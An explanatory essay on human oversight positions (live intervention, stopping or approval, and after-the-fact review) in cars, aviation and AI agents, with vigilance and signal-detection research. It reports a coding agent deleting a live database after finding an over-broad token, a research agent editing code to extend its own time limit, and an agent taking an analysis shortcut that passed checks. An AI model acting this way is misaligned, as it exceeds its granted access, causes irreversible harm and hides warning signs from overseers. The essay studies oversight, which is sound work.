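# Human oversight in real time, by stopping, and after the fact: what each catches in vehicles, aviation and AI agents

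## The three positions an overseer can hold

Human oversight of machines means noticing and correcting the errors of a system that acts on its own. Drivers oversee cars that steer themselves, and pilots oversee autopilots. Programmers now oversee AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. The overseer can also be another program. Some overseers can take control of the machine and correct its action as it happens. Others can only stop it or refuse it permission to act, and others see what it did only after the action is over.

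### One deletion, three overseers

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how it happened. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's machine that carried authority over the whole account. Railway's API ran the delete command at once, with no undo, although Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

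An *intervening overseer* can take over or change a machine's action while it is under way. A *stopping supervisor* can halt, pause or refuse an action but does not carry out the task. An *after-the-fact reviewer* sees outputs or records only after the action is complete.

While the agent is searching the disk, the reviewer has nothing to look at yet, but the intervening overseer can see that the agent has moved from the repair to looking for credentials. She can type a new instruction or take the keyboard and finish the repair herself. The stopping supervisor may see the same screen, but he can only press stop, which keeps the database safe but leaves the original problem unsolved.

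A moment later, the agent has written the command but not sent it. The intervening overseer can still correct it. The stopping supervisor can refuse it if the agent waits for his answer, but he would see a delete instruction and a storage volume's ID, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show that the volume holds the company's live data.

Once the agent sends the command, the two live overseers lose most of their advantage. The nine seconds were probably of little use to anyone, because Railway's server was already running the deletion and halting the agent would not have stopped it. By then the *time to harm*, the time between the first visible sign of an error and the moment when its damage can no longer be prevented, had run out. It can also run out gradually. In a later incident, which TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported as an allegation, a person who pressed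 stop halfway through might have saved many of the files.

The reviewer acts last. She can read the whole sequence, from the token to the command, and can restore the data, revoke the token and change the rules for the next run. The damage at PocketOS was partly reversible. Railway recovered the database, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) put the outage at 30 hours.

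Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, so someone who reads the log the next morning can now cancel the deletion. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of oversight, Baum and Laux (2026) count a delayed check as real-time oversight if it comes before the output takes effect. By that definition, which seems right, the delay has made the morning reader a stopping supervisor with two days to act, rather than a reviewer, even though her habits haven't changed.

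### What the position leaves open

An *approval prompt* is a form of the stopping position in which the machine waits until the overseer permits an action. Like a stop button, it lets the overseer prevent a bad command but not carry out a better one. If nobody is paying attention, an agent waiting for approval stays paused, while an agent with a stop button carries on. The prompt loses this advantage when the overseer clicks "approve" by reflex.

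An overseer's position is separate from the question of who starts the intervention, though people often confuse the two. A driver may take the wheel because she saw the lorry or because the car sounded an alarm. A supervisor who can stop the machine may do so unprompted or may only respond to requests. When the machine makes the request, oversight depends on the rule that triggers it. A fixed rule ("ask before every deletion") works even when the agent has misjudged the situation, as long as the rule covers every route to the action. At Railway, the delay covered the website but not the programming interface, which the agent used. A rule that depends on the machine's own estimate of difficulty has a different weakness, because an error the machine does not detect triggers no request.

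Overseers also differ in how many machines they watch. A driver watches one car, but Baum and Laux describe an operator who follows a whole fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, and a programmer can set several agents going at once. With more machines, the overseer has less attention for each but keeps the same powers over any one of them. This makes the positions harder to compare. Supervisors who can only stop a machine often watch many, while drivers watch one, so a supervisor's poor result may be due more to divided attention than to being unable to steer.

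Overseers also have some control before an agent starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found that they restricted the agent in advance and planned the work with it, as well as watching it run and reviewing what it produced. Restrictions and plans are not a fourth position towards an error, since no error exists yet, but they determine how much harm an error can do. Railway, for example, offered tokens that reach only a single environment. If the agent had held one for the test systems, it could not have touched the live data.

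### The positions on the road, in the air and at the keyboard

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening overseer | Driver of a partly automated car; on-board safety operator with a wheel and pedals; remote driver | Pilot flying; pilot monitoring | User who steers the agent mid-task, edits its command or takes over its browser |
| Stopping supervisor | On-board operator with only a stop button; remote assistant | Air traffic controller | User who answers approval prompts or interrupts the run |
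| After-the-fact reviewer | Crash investigator | Flight-data analyst | User who reads the result or the log |

Several of these roles fit the three positions only loosely. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path, often through the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring* watches both the pilot flying and the automation, calls out deviations, and can take control if the other pilot doesn't respond. An air traffic controller holds the stopping position when withholding a clearance or ordering a crew to abandon a landing, but can also assign a new heading or altitude, which a pilot still has to fly. Flight-data analysts look for patterns in recorded speeds, heights and control inputs, mostly from flights where nothing went wrong enough to prompt an investigation.

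*Remote assistance* is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, usually when the vehicle requests it. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or permit a detour, but the vehicle keeps driving itself. This is similar to answering an approval prompt, except that the assistant can also provide information. In *remote driving*, the person elsewhere controls steering and speed directly over a data link, and so holds the intervening position.

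The standard names for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering body that grades it from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of the grades matter here:

- Level 2, or *partial automation*: the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.
- Level 3: the system drives by itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when it asks.
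- Level 4: within its conditions the system needs nobody to take over, so the car can travel empty.

A Level 2 driver and a Level 3 driver can both turn the wheel. The main difference is who is supposed to start the intervention.

A person using an AI agent may hold all three positions in one afternoon. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which promised users that the agent would request permission before consequential actions and that they could interrupt it, stop it or take over its browser. That promise covers oversight in real time and by stopping, and a user who reads the finished work also oversees after the fact. The user has her own job to do as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), describes the same dual role in a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system for her own readings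 while watching it for errors.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most public discussion uses other terms for these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common scheme in which a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This scheme would cause few problems if everyone used it consistently.

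The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where the human gives feedback that trains the system. The user of an AI agent can end up with all three jobs at once. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "in/on the loop" even more broadly, applying it to requirements, design, deployment and governance, so that it could describe almost anyone involved with a system.

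Baum and Laux try to fix the labels by asking what would happen without the person. If the process could produce no output, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override its output, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. They find the same distinction between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, so it does nothing if the human doesn't respond. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, and the computer goes ahead if they don't.

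Their test applies to each function separately. In their example of an autonomous car, a person who must confirm every lane change is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for a route the car picks by default. The same person has no real-time role in emergency braking, because the car brakes faster than anyone could correct it.

Other writers' labels do not match this test. Someone who reads the logs once a week is *over* the loop in the common scheme, but Baum and Laux place that person *on* the loop, in an "asynchronous" mode. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them in describing the periodic reviews it studied.

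The test also doesn't sort people by what they can do about an error. A driver with her hands on the wheel and an attendant with a stop button are both on the loop, though they can respond to an error in different ways. The attendant and a user who answers approval prompts get different labels, even though they can do much the same thing about a bad command. Baum and Laux argue that a person whose click the process requires is part of that process, and that oversight proper comes from outside it. This is a fair warning about people who approve things all day, but it concerns how well they are likely to judge. A user who sees that a delete command points at the wrong database and refuses it has corrected an error in any ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux themselves allow one person to hold both roles.

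### When oversight is real

A person in any of these positions provides real oversight only if fewer errors end in harm than would without them. Baum and Laux include much of this in their definition of a human overseer, who must be prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has control. Passi and Singh similarly object that pause buttons don't help users who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. An overseer has to notice the error, understand it and still have the time and means to act.

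Hours without errors are therefore poor evidence that an overseer is paying attention, since an attentive overseer and a sleeping one both do nothing while the machine works correctly. The *catch rate*, the share of real errors that an overseer notices and acts on, is better evidence. An overseer who halted every action would catch every error, so the catch rate has to be read alongside *false alarms*, which are interventions on actions that would have turned out well.

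After-the-fact review can mostly affect only future outcomes, and what it catches depends heavily on what the reviewer reads. At a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare the walking speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers found the fault only when they went back over the agent's steps. Such a review can take a lot of work. In another case that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

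European law has begun to require more than a person's presence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

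Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act after delays in preparing the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even then, the article will not cover every agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category of "agent", and that how it treats an agent depends on the field the agent works in, what it does there and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. The paper lists no such classification for coding agents, so the one that deleted the PocketOS database would probably fall outside Article 14.

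## What theory predicts each position can catch

Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but a person could have every ability on the list and still let most errors through. To prevent the harm from a particular error, five things have to happen in order. A sign of the error must be visible (V), the overseer must look at it (L), she must recognise it as an error (R), she must act before the time to harm runs out (A), and her action must make things better (B). Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of preventing the harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

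$$P(\text{harm prevented}) = P(V)\; P(L \mid V)\; P(R \mid V,L)\; P(A \mid V,L,R)\; P(B \mid V,L,R,A)$$

If only catches made in time count, the catch rate is the product of the first four factors. The last factor matters because a person can catch an error and then make it worse.

Because the factors multiply, small weaknesses add up, and an overseer who scores 0.9 on all five prevents only 59% (0.9⁵) of the harm. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so a driver who is looking at the road for only 30% of the visible errors can prevent at most 30% of the harm, even with perfect brakes and judgement. The formula is exact only when each factor is measured on the errors that passed the previous steps. Multiplying a looking rate from one study by a recognition rate from another can mislead, because the signs people look at may also be the ones that are easier to recognise.

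### How position changes the factors

| | Intervening overseer | Stopping supervisor | After-the-fact reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign is visible | Behaviour as it happens | The same view, or only what an approval prompt displays | The stored record, including the outcome |
| Overseer looks | While attention lasts | While attention lasts; a prompt forces an answer but not a reading | Only at the records she opens |
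| Recognises the error | Under time pressure | Under time pressure with a stop button, at leisure with a prompt | At leisure and with hindsight |
| Acts in time | Must take over and steer | Needs one press or a refusal | Too late for this harm, unless someone can still reverse it |
| Action helps | If she can do the task | If stopping is safe | If the fix reaches later runs |

The domains differ most in the bottom row. A paused coding agent usually does no further damage, so a supervisor who can only stop it loses little by being unable to steer. But a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

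Published accounts of effective oversight contain most of these ingredients. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has four things: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers seeing and recognising. Self-control covers looking, since their example of losing it is a driverless-car supervisor whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Causal power covers acting and helping, so "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button don't count.

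Fitting intentions are not a separate factor in the chain, but they affect several of its factors. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass when they doubt they could justify overriding it. These people have recognised the error and have the means to act, so a chain that included only perception and reaction time would not account for their failure to intervene.

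Passi and Singh divide oversight of agents into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention when it fails, and they argue that intervention depends on the other three. The chain represents that dependence by multiplying probabilities, so if the probability of seeing or recognising the error is near zero, the product is too. Their "control" includes limits on an agent's tools and data, which the user mostly sets before the run. These limits reduce the number of errors or the damage each can do, but leave the overseer's chance of catching any one error largely unchanged.

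Sterz and colleagues and Passi and Singh describe what a person needs to serve as an overseer, whereas the chain describes her chances of catching a particular error. Someone who normally meets every published condition can still fail to catch an error that leaves her half a second to respond.

### The time condition

To act in time, the overseer must notice the sign, decide what to do, get the command to the machine and carry out the action, all within the time to harm:

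$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its driving system has failed to detect a stationary lorry, which the driver can first see from 150 metres away. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 30²/(2 × 7.5) = 60 metres to stop. The driver must therefore brake within the first 90 metres, which gives her 3 seconds, even though the car would take 5 seconds to reach the lorry. Suppose she needs 1 second to notice the lorry, 0.6 to decide and 0.4 to get her foot on the brake. (These are invented round numbers; measured values come from simulators and test tracks.) She stops with 30 metres to spare. If she spends the first 1.5 seconds looking at her phone, she brakes half a second too late and hits the lorry at 15 metres per second. Braking still helps,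 because the car hits the lorry with a quarter of the kinetic energy it would otherwise have had.

Because delays vary, a driver whose average delay is shorter than the time to harm will still sometimes be too late. If her total delay follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6, she is too late about 5% of the time. A remote driver with the same reactions and an extra 0.3 seconds of delay on the data link is too late about 12% of the time.

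Nuclear engineers using the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA method estimate two probabilities. *Pc* is the probability that operators would fail even with adequate time, through a lapse in detection, understanding, decision-making, execution or coordination between teams. *Pt* is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*). When lack of time is the main cause of failure, improving the overseer's performance therefore helps little. For example, with *Pc* at 5% and *Pt* at 20%, operators fail 24% of the time, and training that halves *Pc* only lowers this to 22%.

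If an agent's command runs in one second and is itself the first sign of trouble, the person has that one second to read it, understand it and press stop. Even the driver's 2 seconds would be too long, and reading a command probably takes longer than seeing a lorry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

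The overseer can gain time if there is an earlier warning sign, such as the agent's search for credentials at PocketOS. An approval prompt removes the time limit, so preventing the harm depends almost entirely on whether she reads and understands the command.

The agent sits idle while it waits for approval, which gives companies a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Nannini and colleagues propose software that traces which planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and lets the agent continue with the rest. This would reduce idle time but would not improve the approver's decision.

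### Sensitivity and threshold

Most signs of error are ambiguous, so the overseer has to judge the evidence. Signal detection theory is the standard model of such judgements, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight. In this model, the overseer scores every action by how suspicious it looks. Dangerous actions score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the distributions, and the *threshold*, or criterion, is the score above which the overseer intervenes.

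If she lowers her threshold, she catches more dangerous actions and raises more false alarms. Greater sensitivity lets her catch more without adding false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. With *H* for the share of errors they catch and *F* for the share of sound items they wrongly change,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

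where *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the threshold, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A skilled overseer stops 90% of the dangerous actions and only 5% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.93. She stops 90 dangerous actions and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the actions she stops are dangerous.

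Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones makes most of her interventions unjustified. This is due to the ratio rather than her judgement. If she raised her threshold until half of her interventions were justified, with the same sensitivity, she would catch only about 31% of the dangerous actions.

Whether she should do so depends on what each mistake costs. The best threshold, in simplified form, is

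$$\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where *β*\* is how many times likelier the evidence must be from a dangerous action than from a harmless one before she intervenes. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, *β*\* is 1 and she should stop anything that looks even slightly more like danger than not. Her actual threshold is right if a miss costs nearly 600 times as much. For a deleted database against a few seconds of annoyance, that seems about right, and 55 false alarms per catch may then be the correct result.

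The harm from a false alarm depends on the overseer's position. A driver who brakes lightly for no reason does almost no harm, but a supervisor who halts a driverless car on a motorway may cause a crash. A needless refusal at an approval prompt delays the work, and a reviewer who wrongly flags a record wastes only someone's reading time. Reviewers can therefore use the lowest threshold for raising an alarm, although they can do the least about the error they find.

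People raise their thresholds as errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in visual search experiments, where people look for a target among distractors, making targets rarer can raise the share missed from 10% to 30–40%. Most of the change comes from a higher threshold, while sensitivity changes little. Some of this increase in the threshold is optimal under the formula, since *β*\* rises as dangerous actions become rarer. It becomes a problem when a miss is so harmful that the threshold should have stayed low.

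Several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found a stronger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. People answering approval prompts may get similar feedback, as one approved command after another turns out well. But the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues had targets in 1% to 30% of trials, so a rate of one dangerous action in 1,000 is well below that range.

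Sensitivity depends heavily on what the overseer sees. A researcher whom Passi and Singh observed checked an agent's analysis of a walking fly by plotting the positions of its left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so he could spot a gross error at a glance. The same plot could not reveal an indexing error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the curves would still look plausible. However long he looked at the plot, he could hardly have told the faulty analysis from a sound one, and caution alone would not have made him better at it.

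Overall accuracy can hide these differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the design of an AI adviser can shift people's thresholds even when their performance looks the same, and that expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

### What only a reviewer can see

A reviewer who opens 5% of records at random has a 5% chance of seeing any one event, however serious it was. Her chances improve when a fault repeats. If 20 events share a fault, the probability that she sees at least one is

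$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. The live overseer who dismissed the fault as a one-off may never learn that it happened 19 more times.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever she opens an affected record. If she recognises it only half the time, the figure drops to 40%. Seeing one case also isn't enough to reveal a pattern, and her chance of seeing two or more of the 20 is only 26%.

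If a reviewer checks a 5% sample, the first affected record she opens will on average be the twentieth occurrence of the fault, and the previous nineteen will already have done their damage. Sampled review therefore suits faults that do little harm each time but would otherwise recur hundreds of times. It is poorly suited to catching a database deletion, unless the deletion itself triggers the review, in which case detection doesn't depend on the sample.

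Some faults exist only across many events. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of fairness between groups, which overseers monitor across many decisions. A hiring system may reject one qualified woman for a defensible reason, and someone watching that decision live would have no grounds to intervene. Only someone who compares several hundred decisions can see that women fare worse. For such faults, P(V) is zero in both live positions.

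### Bainbridge's argument

The chain so far treats the overseer's abilities as given. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself wears them down. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.
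2. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process. Skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge develops only through use and feedback.
3. Taking over also requires a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to acquire it.
4. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so they call for more skill than normal operation does.
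5. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.
6. A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and weigh more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules.

Her conclusion is that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone in active control could do.

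The premises about skill and knowing the system's current state apply mainly to a supervisor who intervenes, because one who only stops the system doesn't have to fly the aircraft or finish the repair. The premises about attention and speed apply to anyone who watches live. Most of the argument doesn't apply to a reviewer, though she still needs to know the work. Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

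She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so the first sign appears when little time is left before harm. Agents can also hide signs of trouble. Passi and Singh recount a case in which an automated research system from Sakana AI ran past the time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A user can tell that something is wrong when a run hits its limit, and extending the limit removes that warning.

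Bainbridge considered most of the ways that better displays and training could restore what automation takes away. Alarms can direct attention, displays can show the values a process should have, and operators can practise on simulators or take manual control for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI agents, including deliberate points of friction, rotation of overseers, training in the signs of fatigue, and work routines that preserve skill.

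This reply answers the premises about skill. An operator who flies by hand every week keeps that skill, so the remaining objection is the cost. The reply is weaker on attention. Bainbridge noted that operators won't watch a display if failure is very unlikely, and that people told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Simulator training also can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for such cases.

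She wrote that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response instead of a human overseer. If engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures, her argument is best read as being about the cost of training. A human can still take over, but the rarer the failures, the more practice the operator needs and the harder it is to justify paying for it. Whether attention collapses after half an hour is a separate, empirical question, and the answer may differ for drivers because a motorway gives them much more to watch than a steady dial does, even if the car's errors are just as rare.

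### Predictions

If the time condition matters as much as the arithmetic suggests, attentive overseers should fail nearly as often as inattentive ones when harm is less than about a second away. Investigators would then find crashes in which the driver was looking at the road but did nothing useful. When overseers have several seconds to act, attention should make a large difference.

People who can steer a machine and people who can only stop it should notice about the same share of its errors if they watch it on the same screen. Being able to steer should prevent more harm, and this benefit should be large in aircraft, smaller in cars and smallest for agents whose work can safely pause. If the people who can steer also notice more errors, having control must keep them attentive, as Bainbridge would expect.

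Signal detection theory predicts that telling people to be more careful will make them catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. A prompt that clearly shows what a command will destroy should help them catch more problems without adding false alarms. Practice in taking over should improve how people respond to a failure much more than how well they notice it.

The effect of rarity also implies that many experiments will overstate the share of errors that overseers would catch at work, even with the same people and the same screen. A researcher who wants enough errors to count will plant them in perhaps one action in ten, and people who see errors that often should set a lower threshold for flagging an action than people who see one error in a thousand actions.

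## Laboratory experiments on people watching reliable machines

The most direct measurements of the catch rate come from laboratories, because an experimenter who plants a fault knows when it began and can count who noticed it. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors went unseen. However, laboratory experiments use simple displays, short sessions and unrealistically frequent faults.

### Attention over a long watch

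In the Second World War, radar observers flew for hours over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, recounts that they were well trained and motivated but missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth's clock test (1948) simplified monitoring to watching a hand move around a blank dial for two hours. The hand moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once. Participants pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

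Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from this line of research, but it is a stronger claim than Mackworth's result supports. The share of jumps his participants caught fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour and then held nearly steady, at around 70% by the end of the watch. That decline would be serious on a submarine patrol, but it was not a collapse. The test was also unusually harsh, because a double jump was over in a second and anyone who glanced away missed it. A driver has more time to notice a car drifting out of its lane.

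### Complacency

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch. Most overseers have other work, and so did the participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

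For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this *complacency*.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine. The most likely explanation is that people with several tasks moved their attention to the ones that visibly needed it. This is a sensible way to divide attention and goes wrong only when the routine fails. It also means that a user who answers email while an agent runs is less able to notice failures than one who only watches, even if both trust the agent equally.

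The good performance on the single task is consistent with Mackworth's results, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and most of the clock watchers' misses came after that point. The experiment doesn't show that an undistracted person would still catch failures in the second hour.

Another problem with the design is that the routine failed many times in a session, so participants had plenty of chances to learn that it was fallible. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) removed those chances by giving each person a single failure in half an hour, and fewer people noticed it when it came near the end than near the beginning. This is much closer to the experience of a driver whose car has worked well for months. The drawback is that each participant supplies only one observation, so the catch rate becomes the share of people who notice their one failure, not the share of failures noticed, and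 estimating it takes many participants.

### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a target object, and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects and press one key for "present" and another for "absent". Half of the participants could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

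| Displays containing a tool | Missed, with no correction key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

With the correction key, people corrected more than 60% of their misses on the rarest tools. They had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and saw the tool a moment too late. The instructions had warned everyone against this rhythm, which suggests that warnings do little to break it. The samples were small, with ten people in each group who each saw 20 of the rarest tools, but the difference was large.

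The result has a practical use for approval prompts. If the system waited a few seconds after the click before running a command, a user who had approved it by reflex could withdraw her approval. The delay would not help someone who never read the command, because she would not realize she had made a mistake.

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications, the threshold rose by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which may be smaller than this average. Small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

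In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, they instead start to count more things as targets as the targets become rarer. Many laboratory studies give feedback after every trial and many workplaces don't, so the studies may exaggerate the effect of rarity. Errors are also more common in the studies than in real work, which makes overseers look better than they are. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger for a given job.

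Few experiments use targets that appear less than 1% of the time, because they would need too many trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%. Detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell.

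The rarity of each *kind* of item mattered here, so an overseer who regularly catches an agent's common mistakes may still miss an unusual one. Part of the gap could be due to unfamiliarity, since players had little practice at recognising the rarest items. Better training would help with unfamiliarity but would do less for a threshold set too high.

Most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, among them making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms, as expected when people lower their threshold for reporting a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence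 effect* (2025) reported some success with motivation and with misleading people about their own errors. An employer could similarly plant fake dangerous commands among the approval prompts that people answer, but would have to accept more needless refusals. This may be no better than adding a second person. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

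### Doing the work and watching it

The experiments so far varied the conditions under which people watched a machine. Air traffic control offers a more direct test of Bainbridge's claim that controlling a system keeps people informed about it. Under a proposal called Free Flight, pilots would keep their own aircraft apart, and controllers would mostly monitor.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had certified air traffic controllers handle the same simulated traffic in an active and a passive condition. (Accounts differ on whether there were 14 or 18 controllers.) In the active condition, the controllers looked for aircraft on course to come too close to each other and issued clearances to separate them. In the passive condition, they only clicked a button when they spotted such a conflict. The researchers rotated the sectors and changed the call signs between runs so that the controllers wouldn't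 recognise the conflicts.

Controllers missed about the same share of conflicts whether they were actively controlling traffic or only monitoring it, but they detected conflicts later when monitoring. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives an average warning of 251 seconds with active control and 197 seconds with passive monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but not at all in moderate traffic.

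Whether a two-minute delay matters depends on the time to harm. If a conflict develops over five minutes, a controller who loses two of them still has time to call the pilots, but the same proportional delay would be fatal to a driver with three seconds. The miss rates were equal, but such a small sample could easily hide a moderate difference. The controllers were also new to Free Flight and might have become quicker at monitoring with practice.

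Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a related problem in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They compared several degrees of automation, including one where the system needed the participant's consent to act and one where it acted unless the participant vetoed it. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide, and how much control they had kept strongly affected their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the poorer understanding most likely came from the shift from actively working out information to passively receiving it.

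An approval prompt doesn't reverse that shift by itself, because a person can approve a ready-made decision without working out what she would have decided.

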